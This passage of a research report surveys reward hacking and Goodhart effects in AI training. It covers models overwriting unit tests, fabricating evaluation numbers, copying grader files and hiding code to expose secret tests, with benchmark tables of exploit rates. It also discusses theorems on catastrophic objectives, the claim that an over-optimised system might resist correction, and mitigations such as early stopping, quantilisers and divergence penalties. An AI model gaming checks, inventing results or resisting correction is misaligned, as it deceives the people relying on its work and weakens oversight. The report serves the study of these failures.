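They describe this as a threshold in scale, though three sizes are too few to show where it lies or how sharp it is. Knowing how to cheat also didn't determine how often a model cheated. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored highest on the three questions, at 82%, but had a hacking rate of only 48%.

Once a model had learned to exploit the tests, better tests suppressed the behaviour, but the model still knew how to do it. When the researchers replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones partway through training, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the model's answers to the three questions hardly changed. When they brought the flawed tests back, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to develop the first time.

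### When honest work earns enough

A more capable model can find an exploit more easily, but it can also succeed more easily without one. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed these opposing effects in two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion). The models worked on programming problems, earning a reward of 0.5 if the program compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. They could also overwrite the tests, though the researchers did not suggest this.

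Both models began by rewriting the tests, but this mostly failed because the new tests still checked the answer and the models' own programs couldn't pass them. After about ten training steps, the models turned to solving the problems properly, but few solutions worked because the problems were of medium and high difficulty. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that only printed a message. Hacking dominated the rest of training. The same pattern appeared in five runs of each model.

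When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never relapsed into using the exploit. Llama-3.2, which solved fewer of them, still relapsed. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models relapsed, even though neither the models nor the exploit had changed.

The arithmetic of the training method helps to explain this. The method generates a group of answers and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. If a share p of the answers earns the full reward and the rest all earn the same lower amount, each fully rewarded answer gets a push of

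√((1 − p)/p),

whether it is honest or not. Suppose that one answer in a group of 100 is a working exploit. If four others succeed honestly, p is 0.05, so the exploit gets a push of about 4.4 and accounts for a fifth of all the positive reinforcement. If 80 others succeed honestly, the push is about 0.48, and the exploit accounts for only 1/81 of the total. A model that can already do the work therefore has much less reason to drift towards cheating, although nothing in the reward discourages it.

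On a task of a given difficulty, exploitation may be most common among systems that can find the exploit but can't yet do the task reliably. A more capable system would move out of that range if its tasks stayed the same, but people tend to give more capable systems harder tasks, which could keep them in it.

### Differences between commercial models

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 commercial and open models from 2024 and 2025 took improper shortcuts in multi-step computing tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs. Unusually, he scored exploits separately from success, and he checked success by recomputing the results where the model could not access them. Seven of the models show the range of exploit rates.

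| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

The two most successful models have exploit rates near opposite ends of the range. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample this small.

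Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on general text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times as high. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association, but notes that the two models differ in everything after their initial training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models also had higher exploit rates than others from the same company when their training put more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning. However, R1-Zero also completed more tasks correctly than V3, so the pair doesn't fit the second half of the claim, that outcomes get worse.

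All 13 models exploited more often on harder versions of the tasks, as the rebound experiments would suggest. In these versions, the typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12, while the available exploits stayed the same. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though an increase as small as the second isn't significant on its own.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable systems got better results. The benchmark has 30 large programming projects, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests of individual features but not a second set that tests those features in combination. For example, the visible tests might check separately that a database can sort, join and group records, while a hidden test checks that it can do all three at once.

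Every model nearly reached the maximum on the visible tests, and the more capable models, as judged by a general knowledge exam, did better on the hidden ones. So at about the same proxy score, more capable models had better outcomes. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but much of it could be ordinary incompetence. A weak programmer who builds each feature separately may try and fail to make them work together. Other cases are more clearly reward hacking, such as a supposed compiler that consisted of 2,900 lines of memorised answers to the visible tests.

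The same experiments also varied how many rounds an agent had to improve its program. More rounds didn't close the gap between the visible and hidden scores, and in the worst tenth of runs the gap often widened. A wider gap doesn't show that the extra rounds made the programs worse, because the visible score could have risen while the hidden one stayed the same.

### Cheating in a test and damage to the goal

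A high exploit rate can have very different consequences for the person who wanted the work done. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It found a file meant for the grader that listed them, and copied the list. The answer was correct, though o3 was not supposed to use the file. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the checking program and saw that the program only looked for three numbers and a file. It then supplied an empty file and invented numbers, which would have left anyone who relied on them worse off than if they had received no results.

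Both count as exploits, and overall, exploits seem to have had little net effect on success. When Thaman hid the grader's files and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the models completed correctly stayed at about 83%. If exploits had often replaced work that the models could have done properly, removing them should have raised that share.

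In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
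|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. A much weaker model probably couldn't have done either, which fits the idea that some exploits require a minimum level of skill.

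But GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated most often, was not clearly the most capable. METR judged that its abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals. The news site Transformer, in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, put the 11.3-hour figure about level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

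The direct harm from the cheating was that METR couldn't tell whether the model's true time horizon was closer to a day's work or to several weeks'. A time horizon is itself a proxy for what a model can do, so this is Goodhart's law in its ordinary form. It would become the strong form if people relied on the inflated figure and gave the model work that it couldn't do, or if the same cheating spoiled work that it could do.

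## The argument that a fixed objective becomes catastrophic with enough capability

Experiments can only test systems that already exist, and their results on capability are mixed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a standard for calling an outcome a catastrophe. In March 2026 the same researchers published a theorem about when a capable system would cause one. They argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective in a complex environment tends to cause a catastrophe, and that the harm comes from extraordinary competence rather than mistakes.

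In one example, a coding agent tries to reduce the number of power outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Its code has to pass tests in a simulator, so the agent changes the simulator too. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a huge blackout rises.

### The terms of the theorem

An outcome here is everything the agent will observe from now on. A consequentialist objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The objective is fixed if the designer specifies it once, before the agent learns about its environment.

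Capability is how well the agent knows which policies lead to which outcomes. A fully capable agent knows this exactly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. An environment is complex if it has a vast number of possible outcomes and the designer can't count on any particular one being attainable.

Catastrophe means that the expected true reward falls below a threshold, V†, which lies between two reference values. The higher, V₀, is the best the designer could expect from a policy chosen using only her starting beliefs about the environment and people's preferences. The lower, V̄, is what a fully capable agent would achieve if its objective contained no information about what people want.

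### Choosing from a growing set of outcomes

A wider choice of outcomes can be dangerous. Suppose an agent can bring about 1,000 familiar outcomes, of which 900 are acceptable. Its proxy passes every acceptable outcome but also 1% of unacceptable ones, and the agent picks at random among the outcomes that pass. A more capable agent can also bring about novel outcomes, but only one in a thousand of these is acceptable.

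| Novel outcomes within reach | Acceptable outcomes that pass | Unacceptable outcomes that pass | Chance of an acceptable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 910 | 101 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 1,900 | 9,991 | 16% |
| 100 million | 100,900 | 999,001 | 9% |

An agent that ignored the proxy and picked a familiar outcome at random would choose an acceptable one 90% of the time. Following the proxy does better than this when only familiar outcomes are available, but worse when more than about 10,000 novel outcomes are available, even though the proxy is equally accurate in both cases.

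A better proxy would solve the problem. If it wrongly passed only one unacceptable outcome in 100,000, the chance in the last row would be 99%. The theorem is about how much a designer would have to tell the agent to get a proxy that good.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

For each outcome, consider the chance that a fully capable agent could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the designer thinks possible. Let p be the highest such chance for any outcome. The theorem then gives a condition that the proxy must meet if the agent's expected true reward is to reach V†:

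information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The information is measured in bits, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the case that defines V̄. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with the given probabilities:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. The true reward is also unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.

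The proof first replaces the proxy with the best estimate of the true reward that can be made from it. This adds no information and can't lower the agent's expected true reward. The proof then ranks every outcome by this estimate. Even a fully capable agent can reach any single outcome with a probability of at most p, so it has to spread its chances over several, and its expected result can't be better than the average of the top 1/p outcomes.

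For that average to reach V†, the list has to contain outcomes much better than ones picked blindly. Each entry requires at least D bits of information on average. Because knowing about one outcome provides no information about another, the designer has to supply those bits separately for each of the 1/p entries.

Suppose one in a thousand outcomes is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the designer wants at least an even chance of getting an outcome worth 1. With these rewards the proof works without the σ̄ term, and D is about 4 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy must contain about 4 million bits about what people want. With fewer bits, a fully capable agent's chance of getting an outcome worth 1 will be less than even on average.

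### Why the harm comes from competence

The researchers stress that simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. This is more an assumption than a finding, because they set V† below V₀, the value of the best uninformed policy, but it is plausible. Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent taking random actions in the computer game Minecraft would hardly affect a city that someone had built. A random arrangement of the game's blocks, by contrast, would contain no city. Random actions rarely lead anywhere unusual, so it takes skill to reach the strange outcomes that score highly on a faulty proxy.

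This is also why it matters that the objective scores only outcomes. A designer needs very few bits to tell an agent to do nothing, but that instruction concerns the agent's actions, not their outcomes.

A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited capability. The agent starts with equal probability on each of the best uninformed policies, then multiplies each probability by e^(λs), where s is the policy's expected proxy score and λ is the optimisation pressure. If some of those policies will turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ will give an expected true reward above V₀.

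The proof uses a proxy that is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. At λ = 0, the true reward rises at a rate proportional to how much the policies' true values vary, so a little optimisation pressure must increase it.

The guaranteed gain may be tiny. Suppose two policies look equally good, but one is worth 1 and the other 0. If each proxy score is a tenth of the true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the policy with the higher score is the better one 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. The researchers say that limiting capability by the right amount yields valuable outcomes, but the theorem guarantees only some improvement. It also gives no method for finding the right λ.

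### Objectives that people correct

The researchers grant that most known reward hacking is benign and that developers can usually fix it by changing the objective. They reconcile this with their conclusion by arguing that no particular failure is inevitable, since a designer can rule out any bad outcome she knows about, but that there are too many to list in advance. In the last row of the example, ruling out a thousand of the 999,001 unacceptable outcomes that pass would make almost no difference.

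One objection is that developers watch what a system does and revise its objective. A single correction can remove a whole class of failures. For example, a rule against editing the simulator covers every way of editing it. The theorem doesn't apply when the designer keeps supplying information as the agent acts. The researchers themselves propose this kind of continual learning as a remedy, but they leave open when it would work.

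Correcting a failure depends on someone noticing it while it can still be undone. That has been easy with a simulated boat or a programming exercise, but it would be harder with the power grid, where the number of outages could stay low until a major blackout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme for updating a proxy similarly required the robot to change the world slowly enough for the person to respond.

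The theorem also concerns an agent that actually maximises its objective. The researchers say their results cover any objective produced by today's industrial methods. But they acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, which isn't explicitly maximising anything once it is in use. They also leave open whether such a system would behave as if it were.

### How rare acceptable outcomes are

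For a coding agent, the researchers suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The number of outcomes matters more than the length of each description, because the formula counts the bits needed to pick out an acceptable outcome, not those needed to describe it completely. If one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, picking one out takes about ten bits, however long its full description is.

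For this to take terabytes, acceptable outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. That may be true of arbitrary strings of data, nearly all of which are gibberish, but it is much less clear that it is true of the futures an agent could bring about.

The researchers acknowledge that it is also unrealistic to assume that outcomes carry no information about each other. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. They therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known kinds and all outcomes of the same kind have the same true reward. Here, p is the highest chance of attaining any one kind. They argue that p needn't rise much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances.

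This seems too pessimistic about broad kinds. An agent can nearly always bring about some future in which life goes on much as before. If that counted as one kind, p would be close to 1, and the requirement in the numerical example would fall from 4 million bits to 4. The researchers could reply that such a broad kind includes both good and bad futures, so its outcomes don't all have the same reward. Dividing it more finely makes each kind harder to rely on. The size of the bound therefore depends on how finely people's preferences divide up the future, which can't be determined from the theorem.

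A related result needs no assumption about rarity, but it supports a weaker conclusion. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite set of possible states, each scored from 0 to 1 by how much people value it. If the scores aren't all equal and none of them is 1, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic, meaning that strong optimisation of the proxy leads to the worst possible state.

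In one example, two trains approach two switches at a railway junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 to turning only the second, 0.4 to turning only the first, and 0 to turning both, which makes the trains crash. A proxy could match the first three values but assign 1 to the crash, which would make it the agent's first choice.

This shows that a catastrophic proxy can exist, not that a designer is likely to produce one. Suppose she got one of the four values wrong, chosen at random, and replaced it with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent would choose the crash only if the error fell on that state and the new value exceeded 0.9, which has a one in 40 chance. Cross and colleagues also show that if people consider many states perfect, the proxy has to be wrong about more of them before it can be catastrophic. The theorem about bits does more than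 show that a bad case exists, because it concerns the average result over everything the designer thinks possible.

### Whether the information grows too

One comparison between two answers provides at most one bit of information, so 100,000 comparisons provide at most 100,000 bits. That is enough for about 25,000 entries on the list at 4 bits each. If every outcome has less than a one-in-25,000 chance of being attainable, those comparisons can't be enough on their own.

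But a reward model built on a language model can also draw on the human writing used in pre-training. Developers usually train more capable models on more text, so information and capability tend to grow together. The theorem assumes a fixed amount of information and describes the outcome at full capability, so it can't be used to determine whether information or capability grows faster in practice.

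But knowing more about human preferences doesn't automatically change an agent's objective. The coding agent might understand that nobody wants a blackout and still maximise a score that counts outages. The knowledge helps only if the objective refers to it, for example by rewarding whatever the designer would endorse. The agent would then learn part of its objective from its environment, which the proof rules out. The hard part would be defining endorsement so that the agent couldn't obtain it by deception.

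The other independence assumption, that preferences are unrelated to what is attainable, is also doubtful. Marklund and colleagues note that because people evolved on Earth, they need oxygen, which Earth has. Attainable futures may therefore be better than the theorem assumes, though this is less reassuring if the agent is capable enough to change the atmosphere.

### What counts as a catastrophe

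The argument needs a standard that separates a catastrophe from a merely disappointing result. Researchers often compare an agent with the best possible one, but an agent can fall short of the best and still improve things greatly. The worst possible outcome isn't a much better standard, because a malicious agent would bring that about, and the usual worry is about an indifferent agent.

Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points. The baseline value is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, so falling below it is net harm. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it is the expected value of a random sequence of states that is independent of those preferences and that the shortest possible computer program can describe. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

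V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

A robot that knocks over a vase does net harm, but η is close to zero. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that makes the world's present state and likely future better than an arbitrary one.

They calculate both values for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with one good spot and one bad spot in unknown places. Past human effort has left the world near the good spot, and people keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is zero, because a path unrelated to people's preferences is as likely to pass near the bad spot as the good one. An agent that achieves 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

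A bad path across a grid is not a catastrophe, as the paper acknowledges, so it also gives an example from Minecraft. Suppose a player has spent years building a city. In Python, about 12 symbols are enough to describe a completely random world, and so short a program seems very unlikely to describe a fine city. The orthogonal value is therefore roughly the value of having no city. The worst case would be even lower, such as a city full of giant spiders for a player who is afraid of them.

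The definition depends on the choice of programming language, because someone could invent one in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological but don't have a general argument for excluding them.

A more practical objection is that the definition uses averages. In the grid, an agent with an even chance of losing everything gets the same rating as one that reliably loses half, although many people would call only the first a gamble with catastrophe. The reply is that the reward function is meant to represent preferences between gambles as well as between certain outcomes, so if people dread losing everything more than twice as much as losing half, it should already reflect that. This reply depends on a reward function that captures all such preferences, and nobody knows how to write one down.

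The definition also changes how to read the theorem. An early version of that work set the lower reference point at the result of a highly competent agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. The researchers now call the earlier definition "problematic" because it relies on facts about what such an agent would do. The change makes little difference under the theorem's assumptions. If every outcome has the same expected reward, an outcome chosen without regard to preferences has the same average value whether a competent agent or a short program chose it.

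The upper reference point matters more. If doing nothing is one of the available policies, V₀ is at least as high as the baseline. A threshold just below V₀ could therefore be above the baseline, so falling short of it would not establish net harm. To establish net harm, the designer would have to set V† below the baseline.

### A limit at an unknown point

Maier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that even a perfect objective wouldn't produce a system that satisfies it, because the model may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before finding the best solution available. Real objectives are also faulty descriptions of what their designers want.

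Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can calculate in advance where further optimisation will start to damage it. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled way to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent. They add that, whatever its goal, a system acting on its own would gain from staying in operation and acquiring resources. If it were optimised past the point where the true goal starts to suffer, it might resist correction.

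Two of the three errors considered in the argument are also its remedies. Stopping early leaves training incomplete, and a restricted model can't represent the best solution. These errors may make a system less faithful to its objective, but they can also keep it from pursuing a bad objective too far. Each error has to be examined to tell whether it is harmful or protective. Restricting capacity can also make outcomes worse, as it did in some of the regression examples.

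It is also hard to set the limit without knowing where the breaking point is. Developers may set it too low and give up benefits for nothing, or set it too high to protect anyone. They could instead increase optimisation gradually and check the results against human judgement, as researchers do with reward models. Maier and colleagues raise the serious objection that such checks are no use if the first clear sign of failure is a system that people can no longer correct. That objection depends on the claim about resisting correction, and they cite philosophers who dispute that such resistance is inevitable.

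Sohl-Dickstein suggests adding capacity so that the proxy and the goal no longer compete for resources, but he also worries that this might not work for a strong AI. If the AI were limited only by physics, nobody could give it more capacity. This would matter most if its score kept rising with every extra resource it used, as the maths score did in the after-school example, and much less if it could reach the highest score with modest resources, as the large regression models did.

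## Limiting how hard a proxy is optimised

People can limit how hard they optimise a proxy even when they can't tell where it will fail. A limit also gives up some of the benefits of further optimisation, so it is worth using only if the harm it prevents outweighs those lost benefits.

Sohl-Dickstein borrows his list of remedies from the ones engineers use against overfitting, and they act on different parts of the problem. A better proxy shrinks the discrepancy itself. A penalty makes extreme behaviour expensive, as would a court fee that grew with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation brings. Random noise lowers the return on the last bit of effort. Stopping early and restricting capacity, for instance by allowing only ten people in each lobbying group, keep the optimiser out of the range where the proxy fails. (Adding capacity, which rescued some of the regressions, is the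 opposite cure.)

One of his examples of noise is partly random admission. A selective university usually ranks its applicants and takes the top of the list. He suggests making offers at random instead, with a probability proportional to 1/(k + rank), where k is roughly the number of top-tier candidates. If there are 1,000 applicants for 100 places and k is 100, the top applicant has a 41% chance of an offer, the 100th has 21% and the last has 4%. Climbing from 101st to 100th, which turns a rejection into an offer under strict ranking, raises the chance of an offer by only about a tenth of a percentage point in the lottery, so applicants have little reason to spend months polishing their forms.

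Only about 29 of the 100 offers would go to the top 100 applicants, which is a large sacrifice. A lottery confined to people near the cut-off would sacrifice much less, but applicants just below that range would still have a strong reason to try to get into it. Sohl-Dickstein offers the scheme as an idea and cites no trial of it.

### Stopping early

Sohl-Dickstein calls early stopping the single most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. An engineer who uses it keeps two sets of labelled photographs out of training, a validation set and a test set. After each round of training, she measures the model's error on the validation set and stops training when that error starts to rise. She uses the test set only once, at the end, to evaluate the model.

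A researcher training a model can't use the training loss to decide when to stop, because it keeps improving. If she used the test set to choose the best version, that version's test score would overstate its performance, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. She therefore chooses with a separate validation set, and the bias affects the validation score instead. That score is still a fair guide because she uses it only to choose among perhaps a hundred versions of one model, while training adjusts millions of parameters to fit the training set. If a team reuses the same validation set for thousands of experiments, it gradually optimises for that set too.

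A ministry could do something similar by giving a random sample of pupils an unannounced exam in history, music and essay-writing, with no consequences for their schools. On the drill curve from the start of this report, the results would begin to fall once drill passed three hours a week, so schools should not drill more than that. If the ministry then tied head teachers' pay to the new exam, it would need another one, because schools would have a reason to drill for this one too.

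The extra measure also needs different faults from the proxy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models against reward models, then evaluated the results with both a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. PaLM 2's ratings showed more over-optimisation, so an engineer who relied on the larger reward model might have stopped training too late.

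Early stopping requires the designer to set aside data, and it misses any later improvement if performance on the goal would have dipped and then recovered. It also sets one stopping point for everything, although a chatbot may already be getting worse on some prompts while still improving on others. Karwowski and colleagues' geometric rule needs no extra measure, but the designer has to know roughly how wrong her proxy could be.

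### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that does not require knowing where the proxy is wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

Her alternative, a quantiliser, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what human traders normally do. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how common each was in the original distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

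A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The expected value of any cost that can't be negative is therefore at most 1/q times its value under that distribution, even if nobody has thought of that cost. If the traders' average cost to everyone else is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's average cost to everyone else is at most 0.1.

Choosing at random from the top 1% of trusted actions, as ranked by the proxy, can increase expected damage a hundredfold. Suppose one trusted action in a thousand does damage of 1, the rest do none, and the proxy ranks the damaging ones highest. The damaging actions then make up a tenth of the top 1%, so expected damage rises from 0.001 to 0.1. A maximiser would do damage of 1 every time.

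To see what this protection costs, suppose the proxy is in fact perfect and the goal follows a normal distribution.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average gain in the goal, in standard deviations | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the limit on expected harm by ten and adds less to the goal than the previous cut, which is a reason to stop at a moderate q. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the original policy, so its expected harm is at most n times that policy's. This limit is reassuring for n = 10 but much less so for n = 60,000.

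The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If human traders cause a crash one year in fifty, a limit of a hundred times that risk is above 100% and rules nothing out. A quantiliser also can't find a plan that the trusted distribution never contains, however good that plan is. And it has to choose among whole plans rather than one action at a time, because the factors for separate decisions multiply. If it makes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1 for each, some sequences of actions can become ten billion times as likely as before. Training a quantiliser is also a practical problem. In the comments on a newsletter from the research group Forethought, a contributor who otherwise liked the idea described how to do it as an open question.

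### The KL penalty

Chatbot developers usually use a softer limit. They train the policy to maximise its proxy reward minus b times its KL divergence from the original policy, where the constant b sets the strength of the penalty. Moving further from the original policy is then worthwhile only if it raises the proxy reward by more than it raises the penalty.

Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same whatever the strength. A stronger penalty made training settle sooner, at a smaller divergence, so it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early. It also increased the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, so they left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

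They warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm itself also restrained how far each update could move the policy from its recent versions. This seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did, and they didn't know why.

### How a heavy tail defeats it

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the original policy has a 1/x³ chance of getting a proxy score above a large value x. A new policy behaves exactly like the original, except that one time in a thousand it gives an answer that scores above 10,000. This adds at least 10 to its average proxy score.

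The original policy gives such answers one time in a trillion, so the KL divergence is about 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02 nats, which is less than that of best-of-2. If the new policy instead scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, it gains just as much proxy reward with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By using answers further into the tail, a policy can reach any average proxy score with as small a KL divergence as one likes.

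The proxy score rises enormously, but the actual quality of the model's answers hardly changes if the goal itself has a light tail, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. This lack of real improvement is what "catastrophic" means in the earlier post by Thomas and Kwa, so the result by itself doesn't establish net harm.

With a light tail, raising the average score this way requires a much larger KL divergence. If the chance of a score above x were e^(−x), raising the average by 10 would take about 10 nats, however far into the tail the policy went. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average value of the goal without limit.

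The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. The researchers consider it more likely that KL divergence and reward would grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a chatbot looked roughly normal, while the larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

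Light-tailed errors make the reversals that Gao and colleagues measured harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues attribute the reversals to errors that depend on an answer's quality, since the features that inflate its score may also make it worse. A KL penalty doesn't always protect against such errors either.

Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tail failure, but it can introduce a new mismatch between the reward and the true goal. An agent that trades shares should account for rare, huge gains and losses, and a capped reward would train it to ignore them.

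### A steeper penalty

*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which penalises behaviour that was originally very rare much more heavily. It is the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original one, averaged over the actions the new policy takes, minus one. In the heavy-tail example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a χ² divergence of about a million, and the one with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100 million. Going further into the tail therefore increases the penalty instead of reducing it.

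Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the original policy, and measure gains in both by their standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in *Correlated Proxies* that

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. A change of policy can raise the uncorrelated part by at most √χ² times that part's standard deviation, so any further proxy gain must come from a rise in the true reward. For example, if r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. A proxy gain of 0.6 standard deviations or less doesn't guarantee any true gain, because the uncorrelated part could account for all of it.

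A positive result rules out net harm relative to the original policy, even if the errors aren't independent. The designer has to know r, but she can estimate it from a sample of the original policy's behaviour, which is easier to examine than what an optimiser might do later.

In tasks with many steps, the penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions. A system that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time stays close to the original policy in every decision, but over time it can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

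They tested the penalties in five simulated tasks, with five runs for each setting. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
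| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did net harm in all five tasks, compared with original policies that the researchers had built to be sensible. (For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and the χ² penalty applied only to its answers, since each answer is a single step.)

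The last column shows how far the penalties fell short of training on the true reward. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the gain available from that training, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11%. A KL penalty on the situations alone did best in the pandemic task, with 21%.

These figures also make the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward would need a third measure to choose the strength, just as she would to decide when to stop early. However, the χ² penalties on situations worked well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions alone. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

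### Drawing more answers safely

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, so drawing more answers to find a good one also creates more chances for a large error in the reward model's scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that if ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the original policy's answers, its average error on the chosen answer can reach √n·ε. With scores between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, this upper limit is 0.1 for n = 4 and 0.5 for n = 100. They also prove that in bad cases the loss grows roughly in proportion to √n.

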